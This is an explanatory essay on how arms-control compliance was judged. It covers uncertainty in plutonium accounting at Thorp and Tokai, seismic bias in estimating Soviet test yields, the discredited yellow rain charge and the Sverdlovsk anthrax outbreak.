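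A large plant cannot take stock every week, since according to Lyman the job takes about a week and includes cleaning out the equipment. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown this requires by estimating how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. It performed poorly at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, where the goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. In 2001 the operator and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described the system there as fully operational. A feed pipe then leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and the escaped liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accounts did give the first sign of trouble, in March 2005, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning, but nobody confirmed the leak until a month later.

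The other answer to Miller is that safeguards need not rely on accounting alone. The IAEA calls accounting a measure "of fundamental importance" but combines it with containment and surveillance: walls that leave few ways out, seals that show tampering, and cameras. This evidence is independent of the accounts, since a calibration error in the laboratory has no effect on a seal. Someone who steals 8 kg of plutonium without its showing up in the annual balance may still have to carry it past a camera.

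But a broken seal doesn't show how much plutonium is missing, if any. To find out, inspectors have to measure again, and in a bulk plant the new measurement has the same 1% error. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho credited their success mainly to open cooperation between the Agency, Japan and the operator, and the Agency agreed to share an analytical laboratory with the operator to save money. Lyman objects that a hostile state wouldn't cooperate like this and might tamper with samples in a shared laboratory.

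### The Tokai discrepancies

Japan's nuclear complex at Tokai had several large discrepancies. This account of them follows Lyman, a critic. The first arose at a plant that had begun making plutonium fuel in 1988. Powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The operator, PNC, built a system with American help to measure the powder in place, but its measurements were uncertain by about 15%. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. Even if all of it was in the gloveboxes, the measurement would have been uncertain by about 10 kg, so the Agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

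The Agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder, but PNC resisted. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a private group in Washington, made the dispute public. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the discrepancy was below 10 kg.

The same site held scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure well. The measurement uncertainty was between 10% and 50%, compared with an international standard of 4% for scrap. The Agency asked for chemical purification so that it could take reliable samples, but it did not agree on a five-year programme with the operator until 1998.

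The largest figure came from Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that over the plant's lifetime it had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel sent there was supposed to contain, a shortfall of nearly 3% of the total. A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. Still, 59 kg is less than 1% of the total, so measurement error alone could account for it.

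None of this led to an accusation that Japan had diverted plutonium. The Agency could test an innocent explanation at the fuel plant by having the gloveboxes opened, and PNC found most of the missing material when it cleaned them. An accusation in 1994 would probably have been wrong, although the clean-up did not settle the matter completely, because a remainder of "less than 10 kg" could still be 8 kg or more. Lyman blames the delays on the Agency's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, which he says has left some open for decades.

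Confidentiality probably contributed to both outcomes. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides critical of the Agency, quotes the standard safeguards agreement, which obliges inspectors to protect commercial secrets and avoid undue interference in a plant's operation. Confidentiality spared Japan a public accusation, but it also removed pressure on PNC, which gave way only after outsiders had published the figure.

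### From anomaly to finding

The IAEA's procedure has several stages, most of them private. It begins with a discrepancy, which is an inconsistency within the operator's records or between those records and the evidence from inspectors, seals or cameras. Inspectors first look for an innocent cause. If a material balance shows a statistically significant difference, the IAEA classifies it as a possible anomaly. A state can also cause an anomaly when no plutonium is missing, for example by refusing access, tampering with equipment or failing to report a change to a plant's design.

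The Agency reports to the state, usually within 60 days of an inspection, on any discrepancies and whether it has resolved them. In a second statement, it gives the amount of material unaccounted for. The state has to file a special report if it loses more than a specified amount. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection, but it has to consult the state first. A special inspection may cover places and information that routine inspectors do not see.

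Meanwhile, a group in the Agency's safeguards department assesses everything known about the state, and internal committees review the result. Under Article XII of the Agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports the case to the United Nations Security Council. The Agency need not prove that the missing plutonium went into a bomb, because its definition of diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown".

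Only the statistical test at the start of this process has a fixed α. The later steps depend on judgement.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The Agency has relied more on judgement since the early 1990s, when the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq showed that perfect accounts at declared plants were not enough. It now evaluates each state as a whole, and the material balance is one input among many. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the Agency compares what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what it learns from open sources and other governments. Once the Agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, inspectors can do less at some plants. Lyman objected to this in 2005 because it can lengthen the time allowed for detecting a loss.

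The IAEA draws its conclusions every year. For 2024, it found that safeguarded material and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA describes such conclusions as credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible.

Its critics have not changed their minds about the large plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study that reached the same conclusion as Miller. The Agency has not lowered its 1% error for reprocessing plants since then. At a plant with an annual error of 80 kg, inspectors have to rely mainly on seals, cameras and more frequent accounts for assurance that no bomb's worth of plutonium is missing.

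## Soviet nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit: an error of calibration

In the 1980s a calibration error led the United States to report that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments agreed to observe it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990.

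The dispute was about how large the Soviet tests were. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union was testing, because seismometers all over the world pick up an explosion of about 150 kilotons.

### From magnitude to kilotons

An underground explosion sends compression waves, called P waves, through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of these waves at many stations and average the results into a magnitude, mb, on a logarithmic scale. They then convert it into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula of the form

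mb = a + b log Y

They find a and b from explosions whose yields they know. The American government kept its own values secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large explosions in Nevada that is equivalent to a = 3.96 and b = 0.8. By that formula, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.7.

An explosion at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, produces a higher seismic magnitude than an explosion of the same yield in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbs much less. Seismologists call the difference in magnitude the bias. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan without correcting for the bias overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(bias/b), where b is the slope of magnitude against the logarithm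 of yield. With a bias of 0.35 and a slope of 0.8, the factor is 10^0.4375, or about 2.7.

The table shows what an analyst would read, on average, for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| Correction the analyst subtracts | Reading if the true bias is 0.35 | Reading if the true bias is 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 411 kt | 548 kt |
| 0.2 | 231 kt | 308 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 112 kt | 150 kt |

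American scientists had an early warning from one of their own tests, Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons, which implies a bias of about 0.46.

### Half a correction

In research for the Defense Department in the early 1970s, Jack Evernden and John Filson demonstrated the calibration bias, but the government did not accept their finding. When the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report on Soviet tests under the treaty in 1976, it estimated that several were well over the limit. The United States protested privately, and the Soviet Union rejected the charge.

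In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official figure as 0.2.

By choosing a small bias correction, the panel built a policy decision into its yield estimates. If the true bias was 0.35, any Soviet test above about 97 kilotons would on average appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. A government might reasonably choose an alarm threshold that low, but the panel left the threshold at 150 kilotons and inflated the estimates instead. Officials who took an estimate for the most likely yield were therefore treating a safety margin as evidence. Van der Vink and Paine blame the small correction for the accusations that followed, which the executive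 branch repeated from 1981 until 1990.

The government increased the correction several times as evidence accumulated, but at first kept its conclusion. Early in 1987 President Reagan issued a secret directive, which the State Department has since published as *National Security Decision Directive 260*. It acknowledged that officials were reviewing their methods of estimating yields and ordered more studies. The finding of a "likely violation" was to stand in the meantime.

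### Why a lawful test can read above the limit

A perfect correction would still leave random error, which differs from one explosion to the next. Small variations in the rock can focus or scatter the seismic waves, and some explosions pass more of their energy into the ground than others. American officials described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two. For a test of 150 kilotons, that means 95% of estimates fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half of all estimates are above 150. A method accurate to a factor of 1.3 narrows the range to 115–195 kilotons, but half the estimates are still above 150.

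A state that tests right up to the limit will therefore seem to break it about every second time. (The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly.)

The next table gives the chance that a single test's estimated yield exceeds 150 kilotons, first with the right correction and then with one that is 0.15 too small.

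| True yield | Right correction, factor of 2 | Right correction, factor of 1.3 | Correction too small, factor of 2 | Correction too small, factor of 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kt | 13% | 0.1% | 53% | 58% |
| 120 kt | 26% | 5% | 72% | 94% |
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 89% | 99.9% |

A more precise method nearly eliminates false alarms about a 120-kiloton test if it uses the right correction, but makes them almost certain if it uses the wrong one.

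Averaging readings from many stations cannot remove the bias either. Individual stations typically scatter by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units before analysts allow for local conditions. The average of 100 such stations would scatter by a tenth of that, which changes the estimated yield by only about 10%. But all 100 stations record waves that began in the cold rock under Kazakhstan, so they share the same bias. If that bias is 0.35 magnitude units and analysts do not correct for it, the estimated yield is still 2.7 times too high, even though the small scatter makes it look very reliable.

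Rayleigh waves can reveal the bias because they travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as those from surface waves, which corresponds to a bias of between 0.4 and 0.5. An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing stress already present in the rock, but seismologists can detect this and adjust for it.

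### The dispute over the test record

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) reviewed the evidence for Congress. With a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. This comparison is a useful check on random error, but it cannot test the bias because the formula was made for the rock in which the American tests took place.

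The study also reports calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the P waves gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface-wave data, which were available for two of the tests, lowered the average to 150. The agreement between the two kinds of wave is not independent proof, because Sykes had chosen 0.35 to make them agree. However, selecting the six largest estimates tends to favour tests whose yields were overestimated through random error, so an average of 150 suggests that the true yields were, if anything, slightly lower.

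Even with a correction of 0.45 magnitude units, Evernden and Marsh estimated the yields of five large tests at between 155 and 195 kilotons, with an average of 175 and a standard deviation of 5 to 10 kilotons. Random error is unlikely to explain why the average was so far above the limit. They suspected a small remaining error in the calibration, and a further correction of 0.05 magnitude units would bring the average down to 150. They add that the Soviet Union would have gained no technical advantage by testing at 175 kilotons.

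With a correction of 0.35, Sykes's estimate came to about 150 kilotons, but the same correction would give about 230 kilotons with Evernden and Marsh's formula and magnitudes. A correction is therefore right or wrong only for a particular formula and set of magnitudes.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced the 1977 correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and so made tests that had read about 300 kilotons appear to comply. Within a year, Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit. Governments can be tempted to adjust a method to remove an awkward result, but the evidence for a correction was older than the treaty, and the correction chosen was too small. If the true bias was 0.45, a lawful 150-kiloton test would have read 308 kilotons after the 1977 change, which is the factor of two that Heritage found suspicious.

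The second argument does not depend on the bias. The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 immediately after the limit took effect and had reached 6.2 two years later. At a slope of 0.8, that is roughly a threefold rise in yield. An error in the correction cannot remove this rise, because it would change both sets of yields by the same factor. Early tests at 150 kilotons would put the later ones at about 470, while later tests at 150 would put the early ones at about 50.

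The argument therefore depends on whether the Soviet Union used its full allowance from the start. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions two reasons for doubt. Tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its high-yield tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. Neither point is conclusive, but they show that an innocent explanation was possible.

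The Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection* reports that Sykes and Ines Cifuentes estimated the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 at close to 150 kilotons, while people who alleged cheating gave figures from 260 to 800 kilotons.

Sykes (1987) argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that the bias also inflated American estimates of Soviet warhead yields. He checked the correction against non-seismic CIA evidence, which indicated that the warheads the Soviet Union deployed in the mid-1970s had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the estimated yields of five large tests from before the limit were 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known warhead, but a correction of 0.35 reduced the estimates to 400 to 500 kilotons. The comparison assumes that Soviet designers tested these warheads at full yield.

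Some people in this dispute wanted a complete test ban, and others wanted to prevent one. Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up its own seismometers in Kazakhstan. They accuse the Reagan administration of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay a ban. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory is harder to suspect of leniency because it designed American warheads. Its statistical studies also found the Soviet record consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

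### Uncertainty as evidence of guilt

Officials defended the finding partly by citing the uncertainty in the estimates. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators on testing, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300, the upper end of the factor-of-two range. But a Soviet planner considering a 300-kiloton test would have had only about a 1-in-40 chance of it being measured at 150 or less, and the same chance of it being measured above 600. A state that wants to cheat cannot control the direction of random error, though it can exploit a bias that it knows about for as long as the monitor does not. The known bias in Kazakhstan, however, worked against the Soviet Union by making its tests look larger.

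In 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to explain the finding. He replied that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That conclusion does not follow under Bayes' rule. Poor data barely change the odds of a violation, so anyone who concludes from them that a violation is likely must have thought so already.

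### The Joint Verification Experiment

The direct way to correct a bias is to calibrate, by setting off an explosion of known yield at the site and measuring the magnitude it produces. For this purpose, the treaty required each side to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the data that would have improved the measurements did not arrive until June 1988. Even then, many experts saw little value in yields that the inspected state had itself reported.

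At their summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed on a way to address this, according to a presidential statement (Reagan Library, 1988). Each would explode one device at its own site while scientists from the other side measured the yield there. The Americans used CORRTEX, a method in which they lowered an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for large tests. The Office of Technology Assessment said that a well-calibrated seismic network could be equally accurate without foreigners present at every test.

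The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been above the limit. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, estimated 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. It was very probably right, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 will quite often give 155 kilotons for a 140-kiloton test. American officials also knew the planned yield of their own test, but not of any Soviet test they had called a likely violation.

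The second explosion followed in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined P waves and surface waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons. They used calibration curves from before the experiment, so they had not fitted the curves to this explosion. Without a correction for a bias of 0.35, the estimate for the same test would have been about 310 kilotons.

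The American government refused to release the official yield, although van der Vink and Paine say that the Soviet government had given permission. Outsiders were able to check further in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent tests, and its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. This check was limited because it covered only four tests and relied on yields supplied by the accused party.

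### How the finding changed

In February 1990 the Bush administration's first report to Congress on Soviet compliance did not repeat the charge of "likely" violations. It stated only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of tests had exceeded the limit. This wording allowed for the possibility that the United States had misinterpreted the evidence, without admitting that it had.

On 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols. The Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed the protocols and the record of Soviet compliance. The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously that September, after a 14-year delay during which the two countries carried out about 500 underground tests.

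## Yellow rain and Sverdlovsk: one charge that collapsed and one that proved right

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ and toxin weapons. It has no inspectors, and during the Cold War governments had no evidence as measurable as seismic magnitude for judging compliance. The United States made two serious charges under the treaty in the early 1980s. It accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with a fungal poison, which became known as yellow rain. It also accused the Soviet Union of causing an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk through an accident at a weapons plant. The evidence for yellow rain was discredited within a few years. The Sverdlovsk charge was correct, but a leading critic of the yellow rain evidence doubted it until the 1990s.

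### Reports from Laos and Cambodia

The Hmong, a people of the Laotian highlands, had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. After 1975 the new communist government and its Vietnamese allies attacked their villages, and tens of thousands of Hmong fled to camps in Thailand. Some told American diplomats that aircraft had dropped poison on them. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, quote the first embassy telegram about this, from September 1978, which described the accounts as "raw information rather than confirmed fact". (Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the leading critic of the charge, and much of the published record comes from him and his colleagues.)

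In June 1979 two American officials interviewed 22 refugees. Nineteen described a yellowish substance, and two handed over vegetation with yellow spots about 3 millimetres across. Army medical specialists completed 38 more interviews that October. Khmer Rouge soldiers, who were fighting a Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia, told similar stories. By mid-1982 the United States had listed some 400 alleged attacks.

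According to Tucker (2001) in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, the Carter administration first protested privately to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union. After all three rejected the charge, it published its evidence and helped obtain a United Nations investigation. Laos and Vietnam refused to let the UN experts in. In December 1982 the experts reported that they could not call the allegations proven but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence.

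### One leaf sample

The symptoms refugees described fitted no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in American military intelligence, suggested trichothecenes as the cause. These are a family of poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. The government sent leaf and stem fragments from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. He found three trichothecenes in them, and none in vegetation from outside the supposed attack area.

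*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) traces the origin of the fragments through declassified memoranda. A Thai officer had handed them over in March 1981. They reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, but the soldiers had seen no spraying or chemical shells. An American embassy doctor who examined the patients attributed their illness to malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. The fragments also reached Watson with a note that mould was growing on them, an obvious warning because the test was for mould toxins.

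On 31 August the State Department asked for the result in a form it could publish. Watson and her colleagues thought this "ill-advised", since nobody had repeated the test, but officials told them the news would get out anyway. Richard Burt, who ran the department's politico-military bureau, advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to keep the result from the press for a few days to secure "the maximum impact". Haig was relying on one analysis of one sample when he announced in West Berlin on 13 September that the United States had physical evidence of toxins that were "not indigenous to the region".

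In a brief for Congress, Bowman (1983) separated the question of whether anyone had used such weapons from the question of whether the Soviet Union was implicated. The toxin result seemed to settle both, because American analysts believed that Laos and Vietnam could not make trichothecenes in quantity and must have got them from Moscow. If the laboratory was wrong, both conclusions lost their main evidence.

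### What other laboratories found

Mirocha later reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, found trichothecenes in a yellow powder that an ABC News team had brought back from the Thai camps. Government laboratories in several countries then tried to confirm these results.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Trichothecenes found in |
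| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Minnesota | Plant material and powders; about 80 samples of blood and urine | 5 environmental samples; nearly 40% of the blood and urine |
| Rutgers University | Yellow powder from Laos | 1 sample |
| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 environmental, 20 biomedical | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

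A French defence laboratory found none either. If one sample in 50 had contained detectable toxin, the US Army would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none in 251. The most direct comparison came from a yellow powder from Laos, in which Mirocha had measured 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, his highest result for any sample. The Army and Porton Down each tested a portion of the same powder and found no T-2, though both could detect a few parts per million.

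American officials replied that the toxins had broken down while the samples were in storage. Tucker cites a US Naval Research Laboratory finding that trichothecenes on vegetation react with the plant and disappear from the leaf surface in less than a week. But Mirocha's positive results came from old samples. The United States had held the Cambodian leaves for about four months when he received them, and the powder from Laos was seven months old. If the toxins disappear that quickly, his results are harder to explain. Meselson and Robinson add that pure T-2 is stable and that nobody has shown it to decompose under the conditions in which the government laboratories stored their samples.

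They suspect contamination. Mirocha's laboratory had published more than 20 papers on trichothecenes in the previous four years and had handled the same toxins in much larger amounts. At parts per million, a trace left on a flask can produce a positive result. The Army and Porton Down found they needed new glassware for every analysis.

Mirocha and Rosen separately examined tissue from a dead Khmer Rouge soldier, and both reported high levels of trichothecenes, a finding that contamination in Minnesota cannot easily explain. The highest concentrations were in his stomach and intestines, which suggests that he had eaten the toxins. Defenders of the charge answered that he might have inhaled coarse droplets and then swallowed them.

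### Control samples and natural toxins

A control sample comes from a person or place unconnected with the alleged attack, and the laboratory treats it the same way as the other samples. The share of controls that test positive estimates α, the false-alarm probability. The State Department maintained that trichothecenes appeared only in samples from alleged attacks. But Mirocha's laboratory analysed more than 250 controls, and Meselson told Tucker that only a small fraction of those results had been made public.

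In April 1987 an analyst at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, where Watson worked, counted the Minnesota laboratory's reported results for 146 people listed as controls and found that 24, or 16%, were positive. The analyst concluded that the blood and urine samples "cannot be used as evidence" of toxin warfare. Meselson and Robinson, who describe this internal report, say that only an audit of the original records could show whether the count is right. If it is, a positive result was about 2.4 times as likely from an alleged victim as from a control. A positive result would then raise odds of 1 to 10 that an attack had occurred to only about 1 to 4.

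Even the factor of 2.4 probably did not come from attacks. Most alleged victims gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks because they first had to walk out of Laos. When Army scientists injected monkeys with T-2, its main breakdown product disappeared from the blood so fast that a test for it was useful only in the first six hours. Whatever produced the positive results therefore probably entered the body, or the test tube, much later than the alleged attacks.

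Food was one possible source of the toxins. Meselson had noticed that 23 of 26 positive biomedical samples dated from the end of the dry season, when villagers were most likely to be eating mouldy grain. Canadian investigators tested 270 people in Thailand and found trichothecenes in five who had not been near any alleged attack. In 1987 British scientists found them in Thai food crops, so Haig had been wrong to say that the toxins were not indigenous to the region.

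Watson objected that the Canadian blood came from soldiers in Bangkok, whose refrigerated food might grow different moulds from villagers' food. She also pointed out that only one of 13 strains of the relevant mould from Thailand had produced trichothecenes in the laboratory. Both objections concern how common the toxins were among people who lived like the Hmong, which the government needed to know before it accused anyone. Tucker notes that the government never established whether its own controls had eaten the same food as the alleged victims.

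The size of the difference depends heavily on the choice of controls. Mirocha's rate of positives among alleged victims was roughly 20 times the Canadian rate of about 2%, but 2.4 times the rate in his own laboratory's controls. The second comparison is better because it includes that laboratory's errors as well as the toxins in people's food.

### Questioning the witnesses

Like the laboratory work, the early interviews had no controls. The Army team's Hmong interpreters chose only refugees who said they had witnessed an attack. The questionnaire began with questions about the person's health "prior to this incident" and their location when it happened, which presupposed an attack. Tucker adds that former officers of the Hmong army ran the main camps, and that many refugees hoped cooperating would help them get asylum in the West. Interviewers using this procedure would collect reports of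 attacks whether or not any took place, so the reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

At the embassy's request, the State and Defense Departments sent a joint team to Thailand in November 1983 to investigate more carefully. The team reinterviewed earlier witnesses and questioned others who had been in the same places. One man had described seeing gas attacks on a village "with his own eyes". When the team asked how he could have seen them while fighting in the jungle far away, he said he had heard about them from others. A woman whom a British nurse had recorded as a victim denied ever experiencing an attack. A third refugee reported gassing when interviewed in a group but denied it when interviewed alone.

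Most of the alleged attacks in Laos were supposed to have occurred around Phu Bia, the country's highest mountain. The team found a resistance leader who had lived there for eight years, and he had never seen any sign of one. Three families whose houses had stood ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The Hmong reckoned time by seasons, yet many of the 1979 interviews gave an exact day. This weakened a second strand of the American case. Haig's report to Congress claimed that intelligence had placed military activity at the time and place of every lethal attack, but if interviewers had coaxed the dates out of witnesses, the match meant little. (In a region under constant attack, military activity would have matched most dates anyway.)

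The reported symptoms were not consistent either. Haig's report described a common pattern that pointed to trichothecenes, but Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, went through the records of 217 interviews and found the full pattern in five.

In November 1985 the joint team told Washington that the information on yellow rain in Laos was still "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this. Military intelligence argued that the attacks had largely stopped by the time the team arrived, so its failure to find any proved nothing about earlier years. Meselson and Robinson answer that refugees kept reporting attacks after 1983. The team investigated 36 of these reports in seven months and found medical confirmation for none. If those reports were false, similar reports from before 1983 need independent support. The Phu Bia witness had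 been on the mountain throughout the supposed peak of the attacks.

### Pollen and bees

For more than two years American laboratories had tested the yellow spots for poisons without finding out what they were made of. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down put a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and pollen was the main component of every one.

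American officials fitted the pollen into their theory. At a press briefing in November 1982, Watson said the pollen would carry dried toxin into the lungs, and called the combination a "very clever mixture". However, the spots did not tend to turn into breathable dust, and Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots contained the same blend, even on a single leaf, and a Soviet factory would hardly have produced such variation. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild bees in Thailand, heard the spots described over the telephone and said they were bee faeces. Further tests supported him by showing that the pollen grains were empty husks, as they are after a bee has digested them.

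Nobody then knew whether Asian honeybees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague were near Chiang Mai when large numbers of bees left their nests, flew almost too high to see, and covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots in a few minutes. A similar shower fell on the joint American team the next month. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified leaves spotted with bee faeces as the poison. In 1976 some Chinese villagers had also mistaken yellow showers for poison from aircraft. Scientists from Nanjing found pollen and traced it to bees, but Western investigators did not learn of their article until 1983.

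Bee faeces are harmless, so they cannot account for the deaths and injuries. If they are what witnesses saw and collected, the testimony of an attack can be true only if some other agent fell at the same time and nobody noticed or sampled it. The Hmong were certainly dying, from disease, shelling and hunger on the march, and Meselson and Robinson think people connected these deaths with the yellow showers.

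### The case for an open verdict

Tucker, who directed a programme on chemical and biological weapons at the Monterey Institute, accepts most of these criticisms but still calls the matter a mystery. He points out that many military analysts agreed early on that some kind of chemical warfare was taking place. A 1969 American military memorandum listed four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces seemed to have used an unknown incapacitating gas, and he suggests that something similar may have reached Laos. Bruno Schiefer, a Canadian veterinary pathologist, argued that no known local disease affects people, animals and plants alike, as the alleged agent did.

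Defenders of the charge asked why bee droppings would alarm only villages under communist attack when bees had lived in the region for centuries. Meselson replied that reports and samples came in when American officials were visiting the camps to collect them. The Chinese episode also shows that yellow showers could frighten people far from any war.

Nobody ever recovered a chemical munition from Laos or Cambodia, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the charge. More than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets, and attacks on the scale described would have taken tonnes of toxin. A retired CIA officer recalled that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners he and his colleagues had questioned knew anything of such weapons. This evidence makes the hundreds of lethal attacks that Washington alleged very unlikely, though it does not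 exclude a few attacks with an unknown gas.

A later study, *Systematic reanalysis in a chemical-and-biological-weapons use investigation*, is more favourable to the charge. Katz and Singer applied a formal method to a large body of declassified evidence and concluded that it "strongly supports" the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used, though they did not reach a definitive judgement. No method of weighing evidence can correct for interviews that excluded people who had seen nothing, so their conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence that does not depend on those interviews.

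Gary Crocker, who led the State Department's investigation, still defended it in 2012. He said that an ABC crew had filmed refugees giving blood and followed the samples on to the aircraft, and that the blood contained the toxins. The film rules out tampering on the way, but the toxins could still have come from mouldy food or from contamination in the laboratory.

Officially, the United States still stands by the charge. The Reagan administration repeated it in annual reports on Soviet compliance from 1984. Tucker found in 2001 that Washington had not retracted it, and Zadrozny, introducing Crocker's interview in 2021, wrote that it never had. But Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

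### The outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city east of the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The disease normally affects cattle and sheep, but people can catch it by eating infected meat, touching sick animals or breathing in spores. Anthrax weapons are designed to infect people through inhaled spores. A military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, stood inside the city.

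*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the case through declassified documents. The first rumours came from Soviet émigrés in October 1979. The CIA judged that there was too little evidence to blame illegal weapons work. When more detailed reports appeared early in 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The CIA then called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling".

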